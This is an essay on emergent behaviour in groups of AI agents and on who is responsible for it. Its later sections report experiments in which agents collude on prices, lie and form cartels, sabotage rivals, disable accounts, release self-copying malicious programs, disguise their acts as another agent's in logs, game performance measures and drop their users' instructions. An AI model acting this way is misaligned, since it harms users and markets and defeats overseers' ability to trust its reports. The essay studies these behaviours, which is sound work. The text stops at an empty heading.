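# Emergent behaviour in AI systems without a central coordinator, and who or what is responsible for it

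## What does it mean that no single component produced an outcome?

Emergent behaviour in a system of artificial intelligence (AI) programs is a pattern across the whole system that arises from interaction between its parts and is not in any part's specification. It can be useful, as when programs divide up a job sensibly without being told to, or harmful, as when automated sellers gradually come to match each other's prices. When it is harmful, people often say that no single component produced it, and some conclude that no one is responsible.

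In a hypothetical case, a retailer's purchasing agent orders spare parts from a manufacturer's sales agent and enters Friday as the deadline, meaning the day the parts arrive. The manufacturer's agent takes Friday to be the day they leave the warehouse. It has them packed in time and books a haulier, whose agent sends a van on Friday afternoon, as booked. The parts arrive on Monday. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes how a field labelled "deadline" can mean different things to two organisations even when their agents use the same message format. No agent reports an error, because each acts correctly on its own reading, and afterwards each company can insist that its agent did nothing wrong.

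A component is any part of such a system that acts or decides, whether an AI agent, an ordinary program, a person or an organisation. An agent is an AI model running in a loop in which it plans, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment service, and observes the results. The model is now usually a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more text. Reid and colleagues require this loop, so they do not count a model that answers one prompt and stops as an agent. An orchestrator is a component that assigns work to the others and combines their results; the delivery had none. A shared medium is a place that several components read and change, such as a code repository, a market or a message board. Components affect one another through it, sometimes without exchanging any messages.

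People and companies belong on the list of components because counting only the software makes it easy to conclude that no component is responsible. That count leaves out the employee who connected two ordering systems without checking what "deadline" meant.

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, distinguish the "micro-level" of the components from the "macro-level" of the whole, and point out that components that behave well need not produce a good result. They call behaviour emergent when it arises through interaction and no one can deduce or explain it from the components alone. Philosophers have read "no one can" in both a weak and a strong sense.

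### Weak and strong emergence

The weak reading comes from the philosopher Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997). It concerns systems made of small parts, with a rule that fixes how each part's state changes from one moment to the next. Bedau calls a large-scale state of such a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the conditions outside it (the starting state, later inputs and any chance events), but only by simulation. Simulation means working through the steps one after another, so the work grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead one wants to see.

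Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells, each either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives only if two or three were. The rule doesn't include movement, yet one arrangement of five living cells, the "glider", travels across the grid, one cell diagonally every four steps. The glider's behaviour is easy to work out from the rule. Another five-cell arrangement, the R pentomino, throws out debris and gliders in all directions. Bedau asks whether it will grow for ever, and as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to let it run.

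Strong emergence, in the version Bedau criticises, is the much larger claim that a property of the whole acts directly on the parts, with a causal power that does not come from anything the parts do. He finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and complains that its defenders kept citing the same few papers, by then about twenty-five years old, as evidence that it was useful in science.

Only the weak kind is at issue with AI agents. In the delivery, every step from the order form to the van ran through some component, and anyone with the messages and instructions could trace how the delivery slipped from Friday to Monday. On this reading, the delay fits Darius and colleagues' definition, because no agent examined alone contains it, but the agents and their messages together do. So if "no single component produced it" is true, it means that several components produced the delay together, not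 that something other than the components did.

One objection to Bedau's definition is that, because it rests on what cannot be derived, it describes only the limits of our knowledge and not the system itself. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* sets out this objection and tries to answer it. Bedau had anticipated it, arguing that even a calculator of unlimited speed would still have to go through the steps. *Setting the Demons Loose* makes a different criticism, that the need for step-by-step computation does not guarantee unpredictability. This second criticism seems more important for responsibility. A company that cannot calculate what its agents will do together may still be able to run a trial and watch, so weak emergence by itself does not excuse anyone from trying to foresee what will happen.

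Emergence is also arguably a matter of degree, measured by how much simulation a result requires. By that measure, the late delivery is barely emergent, since it can be derived in three steps. A market of several thousand trading agents would be much more emergent.

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different runs. Bedau counts each accidental effect as an outside condition, so the outcome can still be derived once those effects are given. If nobody recorded them, the outcome is harder to explain but no more emergent.

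### An orchestrator, a pipeline or peers

How much control any one component has depends on how the system is arranged. With a central orchestrator, as the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) defines it, one component holds decision authority over the whole collaboration. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a software review in which a lead agent sends the security, test and style checks to separate subagents and merges their results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists clear accountability as an advantage of this arrangement. One disadvantage is that a confused manager can cause the whole system to fail. Another is that anything one subagent learns has to pass through the lead agent to reach another, and Anthropic warns that details are often lost on the way.

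A fixed pipeline has no such manager. An insurance claim might pass from a program that extracts the figures to an agent that assesses them and then to one that drafts the payment, always in that order. No component directs the others while the pipeline runs, but they still follow a plan because a designer set the order beforehand. An investigator can also examine the boundaries between stages, and for that reason *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) rates pipelines as often easier to evaluate, and groups of peers as harder to audit.

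In a group of peer agents, none is in charge. Agents message one another directly, or all of them read and write to a common store. Anthropic describes a research group of this kind, in which an agent reading academic papers notes an important researcher's name in the store, and an agent covering industry sees the note and looks into the researcher's company without being told to. Coordination through traces left in a shared medium is known as stigmergy. Because no agent directs the others, two agents can also pursue the same lead, or answer each other's notes indefinitely without making progress.

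The three companies in the delivery were also peers, although none of them set out to build a leaderless system. Such systems may usually arise unintentionally. Reid and colleagues consulted industry representatives in 2026 and found that organisations rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, with coding tools the main exception. But agents working for different people could still encounter each other through shared documents, calendars and code.

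Real systems fall between these types. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) arranges four protocols on a scale from outside control, where a coordinator assigns every role, to self-organisation, where all agents choose simultaneously, knowing only which roles each took in earlier tasks. One protocol in between fixes the order in which agents work, but each agent sees its predecessors' finished output before choosing a role or sitting the task out. The order is planned but the division of labour is not, so the question "did anyone plan this?" has no single answer, even for one run.

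An agent's title is a poor guide to how much control it has. An orchestrator may have nominal authority but little view of its subagents' reasoning, as *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) observes, while the subagents act without knowing the wider picture. In one set of trials in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of agents had to build a computer game, and telling some groups to take their assignments from a designated "CEO" made little difference to the result. A group can also seem leaderless to its members when it has a coordinator. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), the experimenters told the worker agents that they were equal members of a team, while a hidden coordinator edited their messages and redistributed them as "policy" updates.

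A leader can also arise during a run. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) describes in detail a run in which five agents with no assigned roles shared a forum and tried to locate a hidden source of groundwater contamination. Submissions were scarce because each agent could make only one every two minutes. For about five hours, one agent split up the work, set rules for the team and settled disputes. It wrote 31 of the 56 instructions addressed to a named teammate. This was unusual. Of 707 runs, 149 contained eight or more such instructions, and one agent gave most of them throughout the run in only five of those 149.

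Leaders are common under other rules. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), four identical agents could each read one message and could give that right to another agent. In about a third of the records, one agent collected enough of these rights to read every fact, and it then answered as well as a single agent given all the facts. The definition of a leader also matters. *Silo-Bench* (2026) counts any agent that receives more than one and a half times the average number of messages, which measures attention more than authority. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes an incident outside an experiment in which one agent came to direct hundreds of others that had started as its equals, though the evidence shows temporary delegation and no power to enforce it. Whether anyone was in charge therefore depends on what happened in the run, and the design documents may not show it.

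### Five claims in one phrase

"No single component produced the outcome" can mean at least five things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would show it to be false | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| No one planned the outcome | An instruction, design or agreement that aimed at it | How coherent behaviour arises without a coordinator, and what experiments and incident investigations have found |
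| No one could have caused it alone | A component whose act was enough by itself | How to divide causal responsibility, and whether logs reveal the agent at fault |
| No one could have foreseen it | A trial, a simulation or an earlier case that pointed to it | Whether anyone can predict the whole from its parts |
| No one is to blame | Someone who knew, or should have known, and could have acted | Whether anyone is morally responsible when no one was at fault |
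| No one is legally liable | A contract, statute or other legal rule that puts the loss on someone | Who is liable for harm that several systems cause together |

No one planned the delay in the delivery, and none of the three agents could have caused it alone, since it took one reading of "deadline" to send the order and a different one to fulfil it. But the retailer's agent could have prevented the delay alone by writing "arrival by Friday", and so could the manufacturer's agent by asking what "deadline" meant. An agent may therefore be able to prevent a harm that it could not have caused alone, and tests of causation differ in how they treat such cases.

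Whether an event was foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. Nobody could have predicted this particular order on this particular Monday. But Reid and colleagues list mismatched terms between organisations as a recognised risk, along with the recognised remedy of agreeing on what words like "delivery" mean before the agents start trading. If the companies' managers knew of the risk and skipped the remedy, it is hard to argue that no one is to blame.

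The choice of components is also most harmful when assigning blame. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) analyses software teams in which a human reviewer relies on automated checks, the checks rely on the agents' own status reports, and the orchestrator confirms only that the procedure was complete. Every component meets its specification, but no one in the chain both authorised the decision and could have understood it. This gap does not make the organisation blameless, since it allowed the volume of work to exceed what its reviewers could handle. Philosophers discuss such cases as the problem of many hands. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework of the conditions under which accountability for AI fails, adds that one party may actively shift blame to another.

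A party can be legally liable for an outcome that no one planned. Suppose the contract defines "deadline" as arrival at the retailer's door and requires the manufacturer to pay for each day of delay. The manufacturer then owes the money even though no one planned the late delivery. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes something similar for regulated firms. It allows that a risk may come from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies rather than from any one supplier's decision. The firm that uses the system would remain primarily responsible, while its suppliers would share responsibility according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm.

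Missing records can make any of the five claims seem better supported than it is. Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why an investigator may fail to find the agent that caused an outcome: the record has gaps, the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify, or there was no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. Only the last supports the claim that no one caused the outcome alone. If the manufacturer had deleted its agent's messages, the retailer could no longer show how each side had read "Friday", but the parts would still have been late for the same reason.

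## How can coherent behaviour arise without a coordinator?

A muddle like the late delivery can happen without a coordinator. It is harder to see how components with no leader and no common plan can produce something orderly, such as a building or a shared vocabulary. Zoologists faced this problem in insect colonies long before AI agents existed. Theraulaz and Bonabeau (1999), in *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, call it the coordination paradox. A colony looks well organised, yet each insect seems to do its own work and take little notice of the rest.

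### Marks in a shared medium

Early explanations of how insect colonies coordinate their work went to opposite extremes. The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler treated the colony as an organism, with a level of organisation that nobody could yet explain. The French biologist Étienne Rabaud thought that every insect behaved as if it were alone, and that the collective work was only the sum of individual work. In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed an explanation between the two while studying how termites rebuild their nests. He argued that what one termite builds changes what the next one does, and coined the word "stigmergy" for this process, from the Greek for "sting" and "work".

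Termites build pillars from pellets of soil that carry a pheromone, a chemical signal other termites can smell. At first they drop the pellets at random. Once a heap happens to reach a critical size, its scent draws more termites, whose pellets strengthen the scent and draw more still. Evaporation and competition from neighbouring pillars eventually limit the growth. If too few termites are at work, the scent fades before the next one passes, and no pillar forms. A few extra termites, identical to the others, can therefore determine whether a pillar gets built. Cascades, in which one component's act triggers the next, also depend on thresholds.

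In 1978 a researcher named Smith showed that a half-built structure can determine what its builder does next. He studied a solitary wasp that builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages, with each finished stage prompting the next. After the third stage, Smith made a hole in the funnel's neck like the one over which a wasp normally starts building. The wasp inspected the damage several times, then built a second funnel on top of the first. Theraulaz and Bonabeau point out that a wasp unable to tell its own work from another's could continue from wherever the other had stopped. The experiment also implies that someone can redirect the builders by altering the structure, without instructing any of them. Someone could interfere in the same way with a message board shared by AI agents, like the one involved in an incident in July 2026.

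The properties of the medium matter too. In some ant species, a colony that finds several food sources settles on the nearest, although no ant compares distances. The scent on a long trail evaporates between one ant's trip and the next, while on a short trail more frequent trips renew it. For AI agents, the equivalent would be a setting that deletes notes after an hour.

A simple model shows how much can depend on the first few marks. Suppose that AI agents choose between two software libraries, A and B, which are equally good. A shared board starts with one mark for each. Every agent picks a library with probability equal to that library's share of the marks, then adds a mark for it. The first agent picks A with probability 1/2. If it does, A has two of the three marks, so the second agent picks A with probability 2/3, and if that happens the third does so with probability 3/4. The chance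 that the first three all pick A is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4,

which is twice what it would be if they tossed coins. As the same is true of B, half of all runs begin with three agents in agreement.

Mathematicians know this model as Pólya's urn, with coloured balls in place of marks. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) reports that A's share of the marks settles in every run, but at a value that differs between runs. If the board starts with one mark for each library, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Economists call this "lock-in". The lecture notes *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) plot five runs of a thousand steps, which level off at different shares. The first few steps largely determine the share at which each run levels off.

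Pemantle's formula gives the strength of the effect. If A has *a* marks and B has *b*, A's eventual share *x* has a probability density proportional to *x*^(*a*−1) × (1−*x*)^(*b*−1). After a single pick for A, the chance that A ends with more than half is 3/4. After three picks for A, the marks stand at four to one, the density is 4*x*³, and the chance rises to 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 15/16. The thousandth agent can shift the share by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

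These results depend on the copying rule. In *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014), the chance that an agent picks an option depends on a weight calculated from the option's number of marks. If the weight is the square of that number, the chance that the first three agents all pick A rises to 1/2 × 4/5 × 9/10, or 36%, and from some point on every agent picks the same library. If the weight is the square root, the shares even out at half each.

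They also even out in a variant by Bernard Friedman, where each pick adds some marks for the option the agent did not choose. Pemantle notes that this holds even if the chosen option gets 1,000 marks and the other gets one. With those numbers, however, they approach one half so slowly that no real board would get there, and early agents could still dominate for as long as anyone used it.

### Conventions from repeated pairings

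A group can also agree on something without a board, through meetings between pairs of members. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues studied this in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2006), using the "naming game", in which simulated agents need a word for an object and start with none. At each step the program picks two agents at random, one to speak and one to listen. The speaker uses a word it knows for the object, or invents one if it knows none. If the word is new to the listener, the listener adds it to its list. If the listener already knows the word, both agents delete all their other words for the object.

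No agent can see how popular a word is, and none has a goal for the group. In simulations with 1,000 agents, about 500 different words were in circulation at the peak, yet every run ended with a single word. Most attempts to communicate failed for a long time, and then, within a short period, nearly all began to succeed. This transition was sharper, relative to the length of the run, in larger populations. The number of attempts needed to reach a single word grows roughly as the population to the power 3/2, so a group four times as large needs about eight times as many attempts, or twice as many per agent.

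Baronchelli and colleagues also prove that the agents must agree eventually. From any state, one agent might happen to speak twice to each of the others, using the same word every time. Listeners who did not know the word would learn it at the first meeting and drop all their other words at the second. If the probability of this sequence is *p*, the probability that the group still has not agreed after *k* stretches of the same length is at most (1 − *p*)^*k*, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows. The proof does not establish how long agreement will take, and the rules do not favour any particular word.

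In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) tested whether people behave like this. They recruited volunteers online and showed each group a picture of a face. In every round, two participants typed a name for it at the same time, winning 50 cents if the names matched and losing 25 cents if they did not. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices. They did not know how many people were playing, and they earned nothing extra for agreement across the whole group.

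The result depended on who could meet whom. In some groups of 24, each person had only four possible partners, either neighbours on a ring or people assigned at random. Clusters of players soon agreed among themselves, but different clusters settled on different names, and on average the most popular name reached only a third of the group. In other groups, anyone could meet anyone. These players did worse at first because they rarely met the same partner twice, but by round 22 they were all using one name. Groups of 48 showed the same contrast, and a single group of 96 with unrestricted pairing also reached agreement.

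These trials ran for about 30 rounds, so they do not show that the clusters would have stayed apart permanently. The trials are good evidence that people can form a convention without a leader or a common goal. Centola and Baronchelli describe this as happening "without any institution", which seems to me too strong if it covers the experiment itself, since the researchers wrote the payment rule and their software chose every pair. Experimenters have since had language models play versions of the game.

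### Sensible choices with a bad joint result

Coherent behaviour can be bad for everyone involved. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described the best-known case in a 1968 paper, published in English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005). The version usually taught uses rounder numbers than the original.

Every morning 4,000 drivers travel from one town to another by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes, and a narrow road, which takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and second on the southern route. The drivers split evenly, so each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, and everyone arrives after 65 minutes.

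The authorities then open a short link between the midpoints of the two routes, which takes no time to cross. A driver can now use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. The first to try it needs only 40 minutes, and others follow. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, compared with 45 for a wide one, so each driver does better on the narrow roads whatever the others do. Everyone ends up using both narrow roads, and the journey takes 80 minutes. A driver who goes back to either old route needs 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

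Better information would not help, because the drivers already know all the travel times. They would all gain by agreeing to ignore the link, but any one of them would gain more by breaking the agreement. Braess and colleagues conclude that central control of traffic can benefit even drivers who believe they have found a better route for themselves. *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, a short note on Braess's university website, calls the case counterintuitive but not a real paradox. An equilibrium, where no driver can gain by switching alone, need not be the best arrangement available.

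The effect of an extra road depends on the amount of traffic. In Braess's original network, with six units of traffic, the new road lengthens the journey from 83 units of time to 92. With two units of traffic, the same road shortens it from 61 to 52, and with twenty units, no driver uses it. A planner who tested the road in light traffic would therefore have found that it shortened the journey.

*The Braess Paradox* lists the internet, electric circuits and power networks among the other systems to which the effect is relevant. AI agents that each send their work to whichever server looks fastest would be in much the same position as the drivers.

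### Selection by competition

The drivers respond to one another, but competition can change the behaviour of a whole group even if no member responds to the others or changes its own behaviour. Suppose a hundred firms of equal size use AI agents to buy supplies. Fifty of them have a person approve each order, and grow by 5% a year. The other fifty let their agents order unchecked, and grow by 10%. After 20 years the unchecked firms do 72% of the business, and after 50 years they do 91%, although no firm has changed its policy or copied a rival. If one of the unchecked firms had closed at the start, their share after 50 years would still be 91%.

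In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) uses the term "RAAPs" for processes that tend to run their course no matter which participants carry out the steps. An everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Critch adds that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going to the restaurant than to talk one person out of it.

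Critch's main illustration is a story about a "production web", in which companies hand over more and more decisions to AI until people lose control of the economy and eventually die out. In one version, the companies automate management first, and in another they start with engineering. In a third, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand more detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract business and the others follow or fall behind. All three versions end the same way, which Critch attributes to competitive pressure. This pressure works as a control loop because any company that automates less loses ground.

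These stories are thought experiments about how such a process could work, not evidence that one is under way. Critch does not think that all such processes are bad, and one of the post's favourable examples is a market in which regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI. Critch describes a race to the bottom on safety standards among AI companies as a process of this kind, but cites policy research which found that industries have sometimes raced to the top.

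Critics object that particular firms and rules can still be decisive. Someone takes every step in the production web, so critics can fairly ask at which step a company would begin to harm its owners if its AI served them faithfully. If the AI served them badly, the fault might lie in the AI rather than in competition. A defender of Critch can reply that the AI might do exactly as it was told. A board that finds regular consultations too slow could order its AI manager to stop holding them, while wishing that every other board would keep theirs.

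Much then depends on how far restraint slows a firm's growth. If human approval reduced growth from 10% to 9.9%, instead of to 5%, the unchecked firms in the example would have only 51% of the business after 50 years. The number of firms that have dropped their checks also matters. If just one of the hundred had done so, closing it would end unchecked ordering, unless another took its place. A law that required human approval at every firm would remove the unchecked firms' advantage. Establishing whether a process really is agent-agnostic therefore requires asking, in each case, what would happen without a given firm or under a different rule.

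### What each mechanism implies for attribution

When agents coordinate through marks, the first to act have the most influence on the outcome, but that does not make them more blameworthy. The first agent to pick library A followed the same rule as the thousandth and had no information showing that its choice would have more influence. Whoever wrote the copying rule, or put the first marks on the board, may have been better able to foresee what could follow.

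Early influence is also easy to miss in the records. Pemantle describes a result which implies that, in a run where A's share settles at 80%, the picks follow the same statistical pattern as if each agent had never looked at the board and had an 80% chance of picking A. An investigator therefore cannot tell from one run's picks whether the agents copied each other or preferred A. To find out, they would need a record of what each agent read before choosing, or would have to rerun the system from different starting marks.

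Chance often decides which word becomes a convention, and no participant deserves much credit or blame for it. But in Centola and Baronchelli's experiment, where payments were the same for everyone, the pattern of possible partners determined whether the whole group settled on one name or several. If a group of AI agents settled on a harmful convention, the operator who decided which agents could meet would be an obvious person to question.

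Braess's drivers share the delay equally. Once all of them are using the link, a driver who returned to a wide road would lose five minutes and save each of the other 3,999 drivers 0.6 seconds, which is about 40 minutes in total but too little for any of them to notice. No driver could have prevented the 80-minute journey alone, but the authority that opened the link could have. It could also have calculated the result beforehand from the travel times and the number of cars. It is therefore fair to hold everyone equally responsible only if the drivers are the only components considered.

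When selection produces the behaviour, the incentives explain more than any one firm's conduct does. Critch regards this explanation as compatible with one that names the participants, since the first suggests weakening competitive pressure and the second suggests making AI systems behave better. Even a process that would survive the loss of any participant can need a particular fault to start it. In another of Critch's stories, two countries each threaten massive retaliation against an attack, and a malfunction in one country's warning system starts a war. The mutual threats made the malfunction catastrophic, but an investigator would still want to know why the system failed and who had maintained it.

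## What have experiments with groups of AI agents shown?

When thirty copies of a language model all make the same choice, they may have influenced one another, or each may have responded to the same prompt in the same way. As with Pólya's urn, an experimenter cannot tell which from the choices alone, but can find out by running one copy alone, or many copies that cannot interact. If the isolated copies behave as the group did, interaction had no effect on the group's behaviour.

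Whether a problem comes from the individual agents or from their interaction affects who should have noticed it. A developer can find a habit that every copy has by testing one copy before release, but an effect of interaction may appear only when someone tests the group. Many experiments with groups of agents don't test an agent alone for comparison, so the cause often has to be inferred from other details of the design.

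### Identical agents, identical choices

Anthropic's August 2026 study is a collection of experiments on groups of Claude models. Some groups took assignments from a "CEO". In an early version of the study's game-building trial, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

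Because the agents started together, most of them probably had no earlier choice to copy. A model that picks this name 60% of the time when alone would produce 18 matches among 30 copies on average, without any communication. Anthropic reports no run with isolated copies, but it explains the matches in a similar way. Agents differ only in their model, the surrounding software and the information in front of them, so agents that share all three tend to act alike even when they have a huge range of options.

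A writing workshop comes closer to a controlled experiment. Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction without suggesting a subject, and several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in one run could not have copied the title from another unless the runs shared some medium. Being able to communicate did not reliably make agents' work more varied. When Anthropic asked a group to make something impressive, over half of the agents built either a compiler that could compile itself or a ray tracer, a program that draws scenes by calculating the paths of light. They could talk to each other throughout, but those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

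Duplicate titles do no harm, but the same habit causes problems when agents depend on a limited resource. In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and could coordinate only through its queue. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,000 requests. A single agent sending 30 requests a second would have needed about 22 hours to send all 2.4 million.

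This overload required both a common habit and a shared bottleneck. A single agent asking so often might have done little damage, and agents with more varied habits might have left some capacity free. The overload is an example of correlated failure, in which many components fail together because they share a model, data, instructions or infrastructure. Anthropic saw another example in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. The agents could exchange messages, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards.

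Correlated failure also complicates supervision. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recommends that a program monitoring a group of agents should run on a different model from theirs, ideally one from a different family. Otherwise the monitor may share the weakness it is supposed to catch. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models.

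### A bias that appears only after a few rounds

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a version of the naming game. The work, which *Science Advances* published in 2025, used four models: three from Meta's Llama family and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the main experiment, groups of 24 agents chose from ten letters. In each round, two agents each picked a letter, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent could see the results of its last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a group.

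The experimenters ran between 20 and 40 groups per model, and with every model a single letter came to dominate within a group. This happened within about 15 rounds for three of the four models, and groups of up to 200 agents also agreed on a letter. Some letters won far more often than others, although all were equally good, and the favourites differed between models.

Ashery and colleagues tested whether individual agents already preferred those letters by asking agents with empty memories to choose between Q and M, 5,000 or 10,000 times for each model. They found no statistically significant preference in any of the four models. Groups of the same agents still settled on M more often than on Q.

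Agents' choices in the first three rounds show where the bias came from in one of the Llama models. In the first round, agents chose M 50.8% of the time. Among agents that then had failed to match twice, those that had played M and then Q returned to M in the third round 84.8% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45.1% of the time. Averaged over the eight tabulated histories, the chance of choosing M in the third round was 56.3%. Agents then met M more often in successful rounds, which strengthened the preference further.

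The bias therefore came partly from interaction and partly from the shared model. Interaction gave the agents different histories, and the model responded to those histories in a lopsided way. A sufficiently thorough test of a single agent would have found the bias, because the table records how one agent responds to each history. But with ten letters, each round has 100 possible combinations of an agent's letter and its partner's, so five remembered rounds give ten billion possible histories (100 to the fifth power). In Bedau's terms, the result is derivable, but in practice only by simulation. Ashery and colleagues used only one model in each group and left groups that mix models to future work.

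The researchers also tested how easily a minority could overturn a convention. After a group had settled on one letter, they added agents that always played the other. An earlier experiment with people had put the tipping point at about 25% of the group. For the language models, it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. The 2% figure came from groups of 48 Llama 3 agents, so a single added agent was enough. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter even without a minority. Operators therefore cannot rely on a general percentage below which hostile agents are harmless.

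### High prices without an agreement

Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game where all had the same costs and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

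Matching prices alone do not establish collusion. Identical agents with identical costs could calculate the same price separately, and strong competition would also push sellers towards one price. The evidence would be stronger if prices stayed above the competitive level and each agent adjusted to what its rival did.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave two GPT-4 agents control of two competing firms for 300 periods and repeated this 42 times. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit. The researchers told the agents to seek the highest long-run profit, but did not mention cooperation or disclose that the rival was also a program. The agents could communicate only through prices.

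In half of the runs, the prompt included a warning not to undermine profitability. In the other half, it included a statement that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, at which neither firm could gain in a single period by changing only its own price. With the profitability warning, prices were higher and the two firms' combined profits came close to what a single owner of both would have earned.

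Fish and colleagues also ran a GPT-4 agent with no competitor. In all three runs, it found a nearly optimal price within 100 periods. This control shows that the model can work out a profitable price, but it cannot show whether two agents influence each other. Three other results do that:

- When the two firms used different prompts, the agent with the profitability warning charged less than it did against a copy of itself, so its price depended on its rival.
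- On average, agents cut their prices after a rival's cut and raised them after a rise, and the response faded over several periods.
- The experimenters rewound runs to an earlier point and replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. That agent then set substantially higher prices, which suggests that concern about retaliation helps to keep prices up.

The tendency persisted with a different model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the profitability warning, and the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Rewording the prompt did not easily remove the tendency either. Economic theory predicts more competition between firms that care less about the future, so the experimenters added to the undercutting prompt an instruction to prefer earlier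 profits. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685.

Two shopkeepers could therefore each write an innocent-looking prompt and end up with high prices that neither asked for. Asking the model beforehand would not necessarily warn them. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no. The market in their experiments was simple, however, with two firms in most runs and no new competitors.

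A developer's training choices can also affect how a group of agents behaves. Anderson describes how Claude models in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses, lied and formed illegal cartels after Anthropic introduced training meant to help them resist hostile agents. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training and to business-specific training. The behaviour disappeared when the company left out both kinds of training for Opus 4.8.

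### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic based its conflict experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. It told three copies of one model to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a shared machine. Each copy was given a different target language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work while protecting their own, in some cases by disabling accounts or releasing malicious programs that copied themselves. Some agents made their actions look like another agent's, so an investigator who relies only on the names in the logs may blame the wrong agent.

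Anthropic sorted the conflicts into four groups by how they ended. A conflict ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all agreed to a solution. The rest remained unsettled. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, a newer model, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models were settled within two hours.

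More capable models were not always less aggressive. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent locked the others out before reversing this and negotiating. Truces also did not give every user what they had asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a performance contest between their versions, and the losers abandoned their original instructions. In one of these, the agent writing in Rust considered which performance measures would look neutral but favour its own version. Agents in many of the other truces stopped to ask a human, and doing so here would have left the choice to someone entitled to make it.

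A single-agent control could not reproduce this conflict, because a lone agent would have had no rival. The instructions caused the disagreement, which escalated because of how the agents interpreted each other's acts. All three agents ran on the same model, so they were likely to misread the situation in the same way. A trial with three different models would show how much the shared model contributed.

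The game-building trials also suggest that newer models coordinate better, though some do this by avoiding each other. Over 12 hours, a group of 80 Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests (proposals to change the shared code), and a group of 80 Opus 4.6 agents opened 980. Few of these were accepted, often because they conflicted. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but typically by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high acceptance rate with substantial work on shared files, and none of the groups made a good game.

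### The same model alone and in an organisation

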